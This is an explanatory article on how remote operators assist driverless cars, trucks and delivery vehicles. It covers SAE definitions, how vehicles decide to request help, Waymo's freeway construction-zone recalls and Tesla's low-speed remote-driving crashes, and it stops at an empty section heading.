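# Remote human help for driverless vehicles: how it works and where it fails

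## What remote help for driverless vehicles is

Remote help for driverless vehicles is assistance from a person elsewhere, over a wireless link, to a car, truck or delivery vehicle with no driver on board. Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks use it when a vehicle's software cannot resolve a situation. In most services the remote person only advises the vehicle, but in a few they can also drive it. Job titles include agent, specialist and tactician. The term "remote operator" covers them all.

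A driverless delivery van on a two-lane city street might come up behind a stopped truck that fills the lane, with its hazard lights flashing and nobody in the cab. Parked cars line the kerb. The oncoming lane is clear, but the local traffic code forbids drivers to cross the solid line down the middle of the road. The van stops a few metres behind the truck. Many human drivers would wait a moment, look, and go round, but the van stays where it is and sends a message to a control centre.

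The van is driven by its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that can together do all of the driving for a sustained period. The term comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineers' association SAE International, known in the industry as J3016. The standard uses the term "dynamic driving task" for the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task doesn't include choosing the destination. While the van is stopped behind the truck, the ADS is still performing this task, holding the brakes and tracking the cyclists who squeeze past.

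Every ADS also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developers built it for. The van is still within its domain, since it drove down the same street yesterday in the same weather, but it has run into an edge case, a rare or ambiguous situation that its developers did not build or train it to resolve reliably. The difficulty is the combination of the truck, the parked cars and the solid line. Double-parked trucks alone are common, and Digital Trends' *How Cruise Self-Driving Cars Navigate Double-Parked Vehicles* describes how Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, taught its cars to recognise double-parked vehicles by their hazard lights, their type and how long they had stood still.

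### Assistance, driving and monitoring

SAE International defines remote assistance as information or advice that a remotely located human gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when the ADS meets something it cannot manage. The ADS does all of the driving throughout. In one of the standard's two examples, a vehicle meets unannounced roadworks and a person supplies a new path around them. In the other, a vehicle stops for an object in its lane and a person sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag. For the van, assistance might mean that an operator looks at the truck, sees its driver carrying boxes into a shop, and approves a path across the line. The ADS would then steer along that path and brake if a car came the other way. The British standards body BSI (2023) explicitly excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance, so the operator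 cannot be relied on to prevent a collision with a pedestrian who steps out.

In remote driving, a person who is not at the vehicle's own controls performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. An operator would use a screen, a steering wheel and pedals to drive the van round the truck. Under J3016, such a driver has authority to overrule the ADS on steering and speed, and the standard does not count remote driving as automation.

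*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether remote operation is assistance or driving depends on where the operator's input enters the vehicle's system, not on the operator's equipment. The paper divides the vehicle's software into stages that sense the surroundings, plan a movement and act on the plan. Input at the sensing or planning stage is assistance, while input that goes straight to the controllers or actuators is driving. Even turning a steering wheel to show how to treat a dark patch on the road would be assistance if the software took the gesture as an answer about the patch and no wheel on the vehicle moved. A path across the centre line is therefore assistance as long as an onboard check lets the ADS test the path and refuse it.

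Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, relies on this distinction. Answering a US Senate inquiry on behalf of Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks, he writes that its specialists can only inform and advise, and that the ADS acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. This describes who drives, but not how much safety depends on the human. Shi and colleagues point out that an operator who declares an area drivable may lead the ADS to disregard an object it had already detected there. They add that the ADS can no longer avoid collisions reliably once advice takes the vehicle outside its operational design domain. In that case, they want the operator to keep watching until the manoeuvre is over.

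In the research literature, remote monitoring means observing and assessing the data a vehicle sends, without influencing its motion. J3016 defines "monitor" in general but not "remote monitoring". Bogg and Birrell gave participants in an experiment a typical remote monitoring display: forward video with a red, amber or green border for the vehicle's own estimate of risk, a line of text with the reason for a stop, and a stopwatch that showed how long the vehicle had been stopped. An operator with such a screen might notice the van before it sent a request. In their replies to the Senate inquiry, Waymo denies that its agents passively watch vehicles, while Zoox describes staff who monitor the fleet but join in only when the ADS sends a request.

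If no help comes, the van must be able to stop safely. J3016 calls this a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash when its trip cannot or should not continue. Its form depends on the vehicle and the fault. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, an entry in a European glossary, gives the examples of a car that pulls onto the hard shoulder of a highway after a minor sensor fault and a slow urban shuttle that stops where it is because its forward lidar (a laser scanner) is damaged.

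Sources disagree on whether the van, stopped in a live traffic lane, has reached a minimal risk condition. J3016 allows a stop within the current path of travel. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that this makes the definition circular, because an ADS that can do nothing except stop in its lane would then always reach its minimal risk condition. It proposes a separate "expected" condition, which requires the vehicle to stop outside active lanes unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than the ADS, prevents it. A broken driveshaft would therefore excuse a stop in the lane, but a limitation of the ADS would not. Under this test, the van's stop is a failure of the ADS if an ordinary driver could lawfully have gone round and parked further on, but if the solid line binds everyone, a law-abiding human would be stuck there too. The industry has continued to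 refine its terms, most recently in SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), which classifies the kinds of stop a driverless vehicle can make.

### Why a self-driving vehicle still needs help

Driverless vehicles need remote help partly because rare events are so varied. Motional, a robotaxi developer, gives the example of a mattress that falls off a truck and blocks a lane. A vehicle might meet that once a year, which makes it hard to collect enough real examples for training, and the company questions whether the effort is worthwhile for something so infrequent. Motional also cites a burst water main, where cars in the flooded street may have to reverse out. Royal Holloway researchers describe a dog-shaped novelty trailer, which an automated driving system may classify as an animal even though it is moving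 along a motorway faster than any animal can run. Although each such event is improbable, a large fleet will often meet one or another of them.

In its reply to the Senate inquiry, Motional said that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026, after it improved its vehicles' lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres. Motional does not give the total number of interactions, so these shares don't show whether its vehicles need less help overall. The fall does suggest that driving round a stationary object is among the easier skills to automate, and that most of the remaining requests are of other kinds.

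Some of those other requests involve judging what people intend. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Research Could Help Solve Last Mile Delivery Challenges* describes a street so narrowed by parked cars on both sides that two oncoming vehicles can pass only if one pulls into a gap. Drivers settle this by unwritten rules, and an ADS has to work out what the other driver will do. In June 2023, illegally parked cars on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, led to a long traffic delay involving two Cruise vehicles, even though the company's control centre was giving them remote assistance. The conference paper *Autonomous Vehicle Traffic Delay Incident and Rapid Response* reconstructs the incident and considers how difficult the operator's role was.

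A vehicle may also need human help because of traffic rules. The solid line is perfectly visible, so better cameras would not settle whether the van may cross it. Someone has to decide whether an exception applies and answer for the decision. Shi and colleagues explain that under German law, an ADS must bring its vehicle to a minimal risk condition whenever continuing would break the traffic code. It must then inform a human "technical supervisor", who may release a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes or suggest another. The vehicle still has to verify the manoeuvre and can reject it if it would endanger anyone. Companies' own limits also raise the question of when to allow exceptions. Waymo's cars do not normally use private driveways, but Waymo's *Fleet response* shows an operator guiding a car to use one so that a truck can get by on a blocked street.

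### A short history

Remote control is much older than the driverless car. Inventors built wire-guided torpedoes in the 1870s, and Nikola Tesla demonstrated a radio-controlled boat in 1898. Engineers later sent remotely operated machines into places too dangerous for people, such as the deep sea and contaminated sites. This is called teleoperation, and a human usually controls the machine throughout. J3016 avoids the term because writers on road vehicles use it inconsistently.

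Both forms of help were in use on the road by the end of 2018. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles still need help from distant humans* (2018) reported that a Waymo car could contact a human for advice in unclear situations, while Starsky Robotics had three trucks that trained drivers could control from an office with screens, a steering wheel and pedals. It also reported that California allowed tests without a backup driver only if someone could operate the vehicle remotely. The British company Academy of Robotics obtained a licence for its Kar-go delivery van in 2020 and tested remote monitoring from a command hub in an office building.

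Remote help was in use before there were standards for it. The 2021 revision of J3016 was the first to include remote assistance and remote driving as two distinct functions (SAE Update, 2021). SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023), issued by an industry consortium, treats remote assistance as guidance without direct control. Germany's 2021 law provided for this advisory role, and since December 2025 a five-year ordinance has also allowed remote driving on public roads.

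By 2026, companies were routinely using remote help in commercial service. Waymo told the Senate in February 2026 that it had more than 3,000 vehicles in six US cities and provided over 400,000 paid trips a week. Tesla, Zoox and Motional also use remote operators for robotaxis, and May Mobility uses them for driverless passenger services run with transit authorities. Aurora uses them for long-haul trucks, and Nuro for vehicles that carry its driving system. Remote operators also help small delivery robots on pavements. Of the seven companies that replied to the Senate, only Tesla said it lets operators take direct control, at low speed and as a last resort.

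### The steps of a call

For the van to get past the truck with an operator's advice, seven things have to go right in order.

1. The ADS recognises that it is stuck. If it takes the truck for the tail of a traffic queue, it will wait and ask nobody.
2. The van sends a help request, a message that asks for information, approval or a path. Motional's vehicles attach a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The message and the video need a working mobile connection.
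3. Software assigns the request to a free operator. Waymo matches each one to an agent with certification for that type of request, so a full control room can still lack the right person.
4. The operator works out what is going on. Waymo's agents see live video from the exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car perceives, and they can rewind. None of this shows them a cyclist whom the truck hides from every sensor.
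5. The operator answers, by approving the van's plan or suggesting another. This is the point at which a hurried or mistaken person can send the van into the oncoming lane at the wrong moment.
6. The ADS applies its onboard check. It can go wrong in two directions, by passing a bad path or by refusing a good one.
7. The van carries out the manoeuvre. The street may have changed since the operator looked at it, and the connection may drop while the van is halfway across the line.

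Response time is the time from the request to the delivery of the answer, including any wait in a queue and the time the operator spends thinking. Handling time is how long one request occupies one operator.

Even if each of the seven steps succeeded 99 times in 100, independently of the others, the whole call would succeed only about 93 times in 100. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a street festival that blocks the van's lane can overload the mobile network and lengthen the queue for operators at the same time.

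If remote help fails, the van can still enter its minimal risk condition. The next step is field recovery, in which the company sends a person to move, restart or tow the vehicle. Motional and Waymo both describe such crews. Until the crew arrives or the truck driver returns, the van blocks the lane along with the truck.

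## How a vehicle decides to ask for help

In a service like Waymo's, nobody is watching when a van stops behind a double-parked truck, so an operator learns of the problem only after the van's software requests help. Several tests can trigger a request. Some are as simple as a timer, while others depend on the software's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, which is much harder to get right.

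### The triggers

A vehicle may ask for help when it can't find an acceptable path. The ADS continually generates possible paths and rejects those that would hit something, leave the road or break a rule. Every path round the truck crosses the solid line, so the software rejects them all and the van stays where it is. A vehicle can also run out of permitted routes. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) describes a Waymo car that reached a closed road on its way back to the depot. The only other way back was a freeway, where the company then allowed its cars only with a human driver. The car pulled over behind the cones, five more Waymo cars and some human drivers followed it into the closure, and a roadside crew cleared the lanes within 30 minutes. The newspaper does not report whether the first car contacted a remote operator.

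The search for a plan can succeed even when the software has misread the scene. If the van's ADS mistakes the truck for the end of a traffic queue, it will accept waiting as a good plan and will not ask for help. A timer covers this case by sending a request once the vehicle has been stopped for too long, however the software has classified the truck. The right limit is hard to choose. Twenty seconds would produce requests at many red lights unless the software exempts them, while five minutes would leave a lane blocked for several minutes before anyone is alerted. A timer also does not help if the vehicle is still moving.

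A third trigger is low confidence about an object or signal. The van's software might not establish with enough confidence whether the truck's driver has left the cab, or whether a traffic light behind a tree is red.

Some requests don't depend on doubt. May Mobility told the Senate that its operators must approve any choice that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". To detect such a case, the software only has to compare its plan with a list of what it may do alone. German law has a similar effect when continuing would break the traffic code. Under either rule, the van would have to ask about crossing the solid line even if it could clearly see that the oncoming lane was empty.

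Faults and collisions require different detectors. Sensors and computers can send each other regular signals, so a missing signal reveals a failure, and the software can check a camera's data against data from a lidar that covers the same stretch of road. Accelerometers detect the jolt of a crash but may miss a light scrape. Operators also have different tasks in these cases. Tesla's operators can reboot a vehicle's systems, and Waymo passes collisions to its most senior agents, who talk to the police and the passenger and arrange towing.

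Passengers can also request help. Tesla says its operators become involved only at the request of a rider or the ADS. Waymo's agents also handle minor tasks, such as checking whether a car is clean or empty. A company's total number of requests may therefore include many unrelated to driving.

### How software measures its own doubt

A neural network that labels objects usually gives each label a score, then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The standard formula, called softmax, raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the van's network scores the truck 4 for "parked", 1 for "in a queue" and 0 for "neither", the shares are about 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A simple trigger would send a request for help whenever the top share falls below some level, say 80%.

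Such a share is not yet a reliable probability, because networks are often overconfident. Developers can check this by collecting cases where the network gave a share of about 94% and counting how often it was right. If it was right only about 74% of the time, they can divide all the raw scores by a constant before applying the formula, a correction known as temperature scaling. Dividing by 2 lowers the 93.6% to 73.6%, which is low enough for the van to ask for help. The correction depends on the cases collected, so it may not hold on a kind of street that the developers never sampled.

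Another method, the deep ensemble, trains several networks separately and compares their outputs. If five networks all give "parked" a probability of about 74%, the picture is probably ambiguous, perhaps because a tree hides half of the truck. If three give it 99% and two give it 36%, the average is the same, but the split suggests that the training data did not determine the answer in cases like this. Monte Carlo dropout can produce a similar spread from a single network by running it repeatedly with random parts switched off. Both methods take extra computing time, and a moving vehicle has little to spare.

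Neither method is designed for an object that fits none of the labels. Softmax shares always add up to one, so the network has to divide them among the labels it has, and it may give the dog-shaped trailer described earlier a high share for "animal". Detectors for unfamiliar scenes therefore use an earlier stage of the network, where each image is a long list of numbers and familiar images form clusters. The detector measures how far a new image lies from the nearest cluster and flags it if it is beyond a set distance. Developers might choose the distance so that only 1% of familiar scenes are flagged. But a vehicle that checked ten images a second would still produce about six false alarms a minute if the checks were independent, so the software has to wait for several flags in a row before it sends a request for help.

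These estimates all come from networks trained on much the same recordings as the perception software they are meant to check. If those recordings include few night-time lane closures, five networks trained on them can agree on a wrong interpretation of one.

### Vehicles that must ask and operators who must notice

Most companies describe systems in which the vehicle has to request help. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and cannot connect to a car at will. Interiano likewise says Aurora's specialists respond to triggers that a truck sends. This lets one person help many vehicles, but a vehicle that does not detect its own mistake gets no help with it.

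An operator watching the vehicles can notice a problem that the software misses, such as a van waiting behind an empty truck. But an operator's attention drifts when nothing happens for hours, and nobody can follow dozens of screens at once.

*FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a computer system that would look for vehicles in need of attention without waiting for them to request help. Each vehicle would regularly send a small message with the nearby lanes, the objects it has detected, their predicted movements and its own planned path. A language model in the cloud would then write a short explanation for the operator and rate the urgency from 0 (the plan is safe and efficient) through 5 (safe but inefficient) to 10 (immediate danger). The message takes up about 40 kilobytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for the raw images.

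For training and testing, the researchers took recordings of human driving and replaced some of the real paths with plausible but worse ones, such as one that sped up where the human had held a steady speed. FleetAgent's intervention failure rate was 19.9% lower than that of a general-purpose model that worked from text descriptions of the same scenes. Its response time averaged 4.4 seconds, and a van at 50 km/h covers about 61 metres in that time. That may be fast enough to decide which of several stopped vehicles an operator should see first, but it is slow for stopping a vehicle from entering a closed lane.

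A more basic limit is that the message contains only what the vehicle has detected. If the onboard software misses a row of cones, the cones are missing from the message, and nothing in it would lead the cloud model to rate the plan as urgent. The altered recordings do not test this, because Peng and colleagues put errors in the planned paths and not in what the vehicle detected. A human who looked at the camera images could still notice the cones.

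### When it pays to ask

A vehicle that asked about everything would hardly move, and one that never asked would have to be right every time. A simple rule illustrates the balance. The vehicle should ask when

p × C(wrong) > C(ask)

where p is the estimated chance that its plan is wrong, C(wrong) is the cost of carrying out a wrong plan, and C(ask) is the cost of a request, including the delay and the operator's time. The rule is a simplification and does not come from any company's software.

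Suppose a driverless van is behind a truck and could pass it by moving into the oncoming lane. Asking for help carries a penalty of 1 unit, and a wrongly timed move carries a penalty of 500. If the software puts the chance of a mistake at 1 in 100, the expected penalty for going ahead is 0.01 × 500 = 5 units, so the van should ask. At 1 in 1,000, the expected penalty is 0.5 units, so the van should go. The break-even chance is the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for the mistake, here 1 in 500. Waiting behind the truck when it is wrong to wait is a much less serious mistake. If its penalty is 5 units, the van should ask only when the chance that waiting is wrong exceeds 1 in 5.

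The rule also assumes that the operator catches every mistake the car would make, but operators make mistakes too, as happened when a Waymo car asked about a school bus in Austin. If operators caught only 80% of the car's mistakes, the expected benefit of asking in the first example would fall from 5 units to 4, which would still justify the request.

If the vehicle can keep driving while it waits for an answer, the penalty for asking is smaller, perhaps 0.1 units, and the break-even point falls to 1 in 5,000. A plan with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong then justifies a request, although 999 out of 1,000 such requests will concern a plan that was right.

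This fits Waymo's account of its own service. The company told the Senate that its ADS contacts an agent in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS can confidently proceed", calling this a helpful redundancy. It also said that the vehicle resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers, though this does not show that the vehicle resolves them correctly. Waymo concludes that the raw number of requests is not material to judging how well its system performs. This is fair, since a car that requests help early and often may be safer than one that requests it late. But the senator also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan, and Waymo's reply gives no figure.

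Needless requests increase the number of staff a company needs, so companies have a reason to reduce them. Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen materially, again without giving a figure. The share of Motional's requests that were about unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% to about 6%, but this doesn't show whether its total requests fell. Suppose that in 2022 there were 100 requests over some distance, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other 10 stayed the same, obstacle requests must have fallen to fewer than 1 over the same distance, and the total to about 11. If the total stayed at 100, obstacle requests fell to 6, but other requests rose from 10 to 94. The first case is more plausible because Motional has improved its vehicles' avoidance manoeuvres and says that paths its agents have reviewed can become training data, but the shares alone aren't enough to tell which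 happened.

A missed request is more dangerous than a needless one, and the rule does not prevent it, because p is the vehicle's own estimate. Suppose a car on a freeway misreads a closed lane as open and plans to drive into it. The plan is certain to be wrong, and its cost might be 100,000 units because people are working on foot in that lane. But if the software puts the chance of error at 1 in 10 million, the expected cost is 0.01 units. That is below even the lower request cost of 0.1, so the car drives in without asking.

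A lower threshold would not solve the problem. The software treats the misread lane like any open lane, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also produce requests on ordinary stretches of road. The other triggers offer little protection either. The software has found a path and registers no rule violation, the car is moving, and there is no fault to detect. A request triggered by a collision would come too late.

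### The freeway construction zones

Waymo's entries into freeway construction zones in 2026 come close to this example. Waymo had begun driving on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, lists 13 entries. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved its cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

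Waymo's report gives two causes: the ADS failed to recognise the construction zone, or it "inappropriately" put avoiding other freeway hazards first. The first cause matches the case in which p is close to zero. In the second, the software may have detected the cones but still preferred the closed lane to some other danger because C(wrong) in the asking rule was too low. Better detection of uncertainty might help with the first cause but would do little for the second. The report does not give the number of entries, out of 13, that had each cause.

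The filing also does not say whether any of the cars asked for help. The version that Waymo submitted on 17 June does not mention remote assistance. The amended version of 2 July mentions it once, in the description of the remedy. The remedy includes software that recognises construction zones better and slows down when the car may be inside one, as well as operational changes that "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered. This could mean that cars now request help more readily, or that agents have more options when they answer. In either case, the help comes after the car has entered the zone. NHTSA (2026) also described the problem as software that may allow a vehicle to enter a closed zone.

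Elliot Slade, a passenger, wrote that in May his car sped up among construction trucks while police chased it. According to SFist (2026), a second video he posted shows that a remote operator had taken over the car before this began. Neither Waymo nor a regulator has confirmed this in the published accounts, and the claim conflicts with Waymo's statement in February that it has not used remote driving. A passenger might also call it a takeover if an agent merely suggested a path. If the account is right, at least one car had human help before it went wrong, so the failure was not simply a missed request for help.

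In the same week, Waymo said that its vehicles safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. The figure is not specific to freeways, but it supports the company's view that such failures are rare. It also suggests that a detector for unfamiliar scenes might not have helped, because Waymo's cars often encounter cones and barriers. The software misidentified which lane the cones had closed.

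A request might have been too late anyway. Waymo says advice arrives, on average, "a matter of seconds" after a request, and the car keeps driving while it waits. At 65 miles per hour, it covers about 145 metres in five seconds. To get advice in time, the car would have to send the request well before the first cone or slow down while it waited.

Freeway rides resumed on 25 June, and by 29 June all the cars had the new software. The entries began again on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in this manoeuvre a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back. No sign or road marking tells drivers to stay behind. Rivers (2026)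 reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. The car had found a path, so a trigger that depends on failing to find one would not have gone off.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the DMV's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", and notes that the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. To have the order lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides nationwide the same day, according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless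 taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) counts this as the second freeway pause since the 2025 launch, although Waymo's recall report also records the restriction in April.

One of the two recalls Waymo announced on 20 November concerns closed freeway lanes and covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers, citing the recall documents, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. He does not mention help requests, and neither do the DMV's statements as reported by CBS News and Kelety, so the public record does not show whether any of the cars asked for help in the spring or the autumn. The first of the two causes given in June suggests that some probably did not. Because Waymo's cars may ask for help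 even when they can proceed, others might have sent a request and driven into the zone before anyone answered.

Two other Waymo recalls show that a car can have grounds for doubt and still carry on. In May, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) reported that its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The second recall of 20 November concerned intersections where a person directs the traffic. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and then temporarily lost sight of the officer. Losing sight of the officer was an obvious reason to stop and ask for help, but the newspaper does not report whether the car did so.

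Waymo finished the software update for hand-directed intersections on 6 November. It had not finished a fix for closed freeway lanes when it announced the recall, and its interim remedy is to keep driverless cars off freeways. It is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can see a closed lane and brake without waiting for the car to request help.

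## What the remote operator sees and can do

When the van behind the truck requests help, software looks for a free operator with the right qualification, in this case someone certified to suggest paths. The operator first gets an alert, which at Zoox is a short message in a small coloured window at the side of the screen, according to a New York Times report quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*.

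### One session from start to finish

The operator connects to the van and sees its camera feeds next to a simplified drawing of what the ADS has detected, such as the lanes, the truck and the parked cars. Cruise, Motional and Zoox built paired displays of this kind (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025, *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*). The operator can compare the two views. If a cyclist appears in the video but not in the drawing, the ADS has probably missed the cyclist, and the operator shouldn't count on it to brake.

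The other information an operator gets depends on the company. Zoox's tool also conveys the sounds the ADS detects and its planned next move. Motional's agents get only the exterior camera and sensor feeds, with no video or audio from the cabin. Waymo's operators can rewind the video, which would help with the van. The live video shows flashing lights and an empty cab, but video from a minute earlier might show the driver climbing out with a stack of boxes, which would rule out a traffic queue.

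The van now sends the operator a question or a plan. Waymo's cars mostly send questions, such as which lane a row of oddly placed cones is meant to close. Motional's cars send a proposed plan. The exchange needs a fixed format, and *When Stopping Fails* (2026) argues that a vehicle must be able to interpret guidance without ambiguity. "Go round it" doesn't specify which side to pass on, how far to cross the line or whether to wait for oncoming traffic. A path drawn on the screen shows which side to pass on and how far to cross, and the ADS can use its own sensors to determine whether to wait.

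Suppose the operator approves a path across the solid line. The ADS then checks the path against what its sensors currently detect, which may have changed since it sent the request. May Mobility wrote in its letter that the ADS can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. A car may therefore need more than one suggestion to get past a blocked street. In a video Waymo cites, a car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. When the road cleared, the car reversed to make space, the agent proposed that it merge back into the road, and it did.

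Companies and researchers differ on how long the operator should stay connected. Wolf and Diermeyer found no published account of a whole session, so they asked nine people with at least a year's experience of remote operation to describe one. In the version for remote assistance, the operator confirms a path and watches the vehicle follow it. The vehicle then checks that it is back on its original path, resumes normal driving and disconnects. One expert suggested marking the point on the path where the vehicle should resume driving by itself.

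Waymo releases its agents earlier. Once the ADS has the advice and proceeds, the agent returns to a pool to take requests from other cars. If the van stopped again halfway across the line, it would have to send a new request, and a different agent might answer and have to work out the scene from the beginning.

The companies log these sessions. May Mobility adds each proposal to the vehicle's log, opens a ticket for review and records its agents' screens throughout their shifts. It does not keep the raw data stream after the session. A screen recording can show whether a cyclist was on the display when the operator approved the path, but not whether the operator noticed the cyclist.

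### From answering a question to driving

Senator Markey's office, which ran the Senate inquiry, sums up most remote operators' work as guidance, approvals and clarifications. Some operators have stronger powers. The table lists operators' powers from least to most direct control over the vehicle.

| Power | What the operator sends | Who decides the motion | Error it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | One fact, such as which lane is closed | The ADS | A false fact enters the vehicle's picture of the road |
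| Approve a plan | Yes or no to the vehicle's own plan | The ADS | The operator passes a bad plan or blocks a good one |
| Propose a path | A lane, a line or a series of points | The ADS | The path leads into a hazard that both operator and ADS have missed |
| Issue a discrete command | One instruction, such as "move forward a little" | The operator starts the movement, and the vehicle carries it out within set limits | The command is wrong, or comes at the wrong moment |
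| Drive | A stream of steering, accelerator and brake inputs | The operator, within set limits | Any mistake a driver can make |

Answering a question gives the operator the least control, but it isn't always the safest way to help. If an operator tells the van that a concrete block in the road is an empty bag, the van may drive over it, because the answer has replaced the detection that would have stopped it. If the operator had instead drawn a path over the block, the ADS would still have classified it as an obstacle and would probably have rejected the path. Shi and colleagues describe the same danger in letting an operator declare an area drivable.

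May Mobility's operators mainly approve choices that the vehicle proposes, and they can't control its steering, braking or speed. This prevents them from inventing a dangerous manoeuvre, but an operator who can only approve or reject proposals can't help when all of them are bad.

Motional lets its agents approve the vehicle's plan or suggest a different path. In its example, a car faces a congested pick-up area, and the agent asks for two lane changes in a row so that the car can use the outer lane instead of waiting. Zoox calls its operators' role "guidance". They may assess a scene for the ADS or suggest a path, which the New York Times report describes as a line drawn across the screen with a mouse. Waymo's agents can indicate that a lane is closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. All three companies say the ADS decides whether and how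 to follow the advice.

Tesla's operators can do the most. They can give advice, change a car's path and issue discrete commands, including moving the car a short way forwards or backwards at low speed (a "nudge"), locking or unlocking the doors, rebooting systems and changing the destination. Shi and colleagues describe a separate category, remote intervention, for brief actions that override the ADS without sustained driving, such as ordering a safe stop or sounding the horn. A nudge arguably belongs in this category. Tesla does not specify whether its ADS can refuse a nudge, as Waymo's can refuse a path.

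A Tesla operator may drive the car if every other option fails. In its letter, Tesla describes the starting condition both as a speed of no more than 2 mph and as a stationary car. The ADS must grant access, and the operator can then drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The system also limits acceleration and checks the connection and the car's condition. Tesla argues that an operator can quickly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it.

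Some research supports the speed limit. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Missy Cummings and co-authors, who judged it unsafe to make a remote operator take over at high speed within seconds. They concluded that a takeover could be safe only if the vehicle was moving at less than 10 mph or was already on the shoulder.

Tesla has reported crashes under remote control even below that speed. In July 2025, a safety monitor, an employee in the car, asked for support because the ADS would not move forward (Electrek, 2026). The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another operator hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. That operator had taken over while the ADS was stopped, as Tesla's rules require, according to a copy of the report in Platform Aeronaut's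 *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Electrek counts a later crash in Houston as the third with a remote operator driving.

The speed limit makes such crashes much milder, since a car at 8 mph has about 7% of the energy it would have at 30 mph, but it does not stop the operator from steering into a fence. None of the several limits on remote control that Tesla gives as examples is a check for obstacles in the car's way. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* adds that in the two Austin crashes a safety monitor was behind the wheel and no passengers were on board. If so, the remote operator was driving even though the monitor had a better view of the fence or the barricade.

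### Waymo's tool for clearing a freeway lane

Waymo has built one tool that is hard to place on this scale. A car that stops in the freeway lane beside the shoulder is in danger from traffic approaching at 65 mph while it waits for a roadside crew. A specially trained agent from Waymo's US-based Event Response Team can prompt the car to creep forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training, and it has little use for the tool while its freeway rides are suspended.

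Waymo describes the tool in the same answer in which it denies that any human can start driving its cars remotely. The tool could reasonably be called assistance, since the agent sends a prompt, has no steering wheel or pedals and can't make the car go faster. But when an agent proposes an ordinary path, the ADS chooses the speed and steering. This tool supplies the speed and steering angles itself, and the human decides when the car should move. Under SAE International's definition, doing even part of the driving in real time is remote driving.

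Under Shi and colleagues' test, whether the agent is assisting or driving depends on where the prompt enters the car's software. The agent is assisting if the ADS receives the prompt as a plan, checks the shoulder and can refuse to move, but is driving, even at low speed, if the prompt goes straight to the controllers. Waymo does not specify which happens. Its public statement *Advice, not control* (2026), issued on the same day as the letter, links to the letter but does not mention the tool.

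*Automated vehicles* (2026) describes a difficult judgement for the remote operator. When a vehicle has stopped in its lane because it reached the edge of its operational design domain, the operator must decide whether to move it slowly to the hard shoulder or whether moving it outside that domain is too risky. There might be debris on the shoulder, or a passenger might have got out and be standing there. If the automated driving system can't be relied on to detect such things outside its domain, the operator has to watch for them until the car stops.

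### What helps an operator understand a scene

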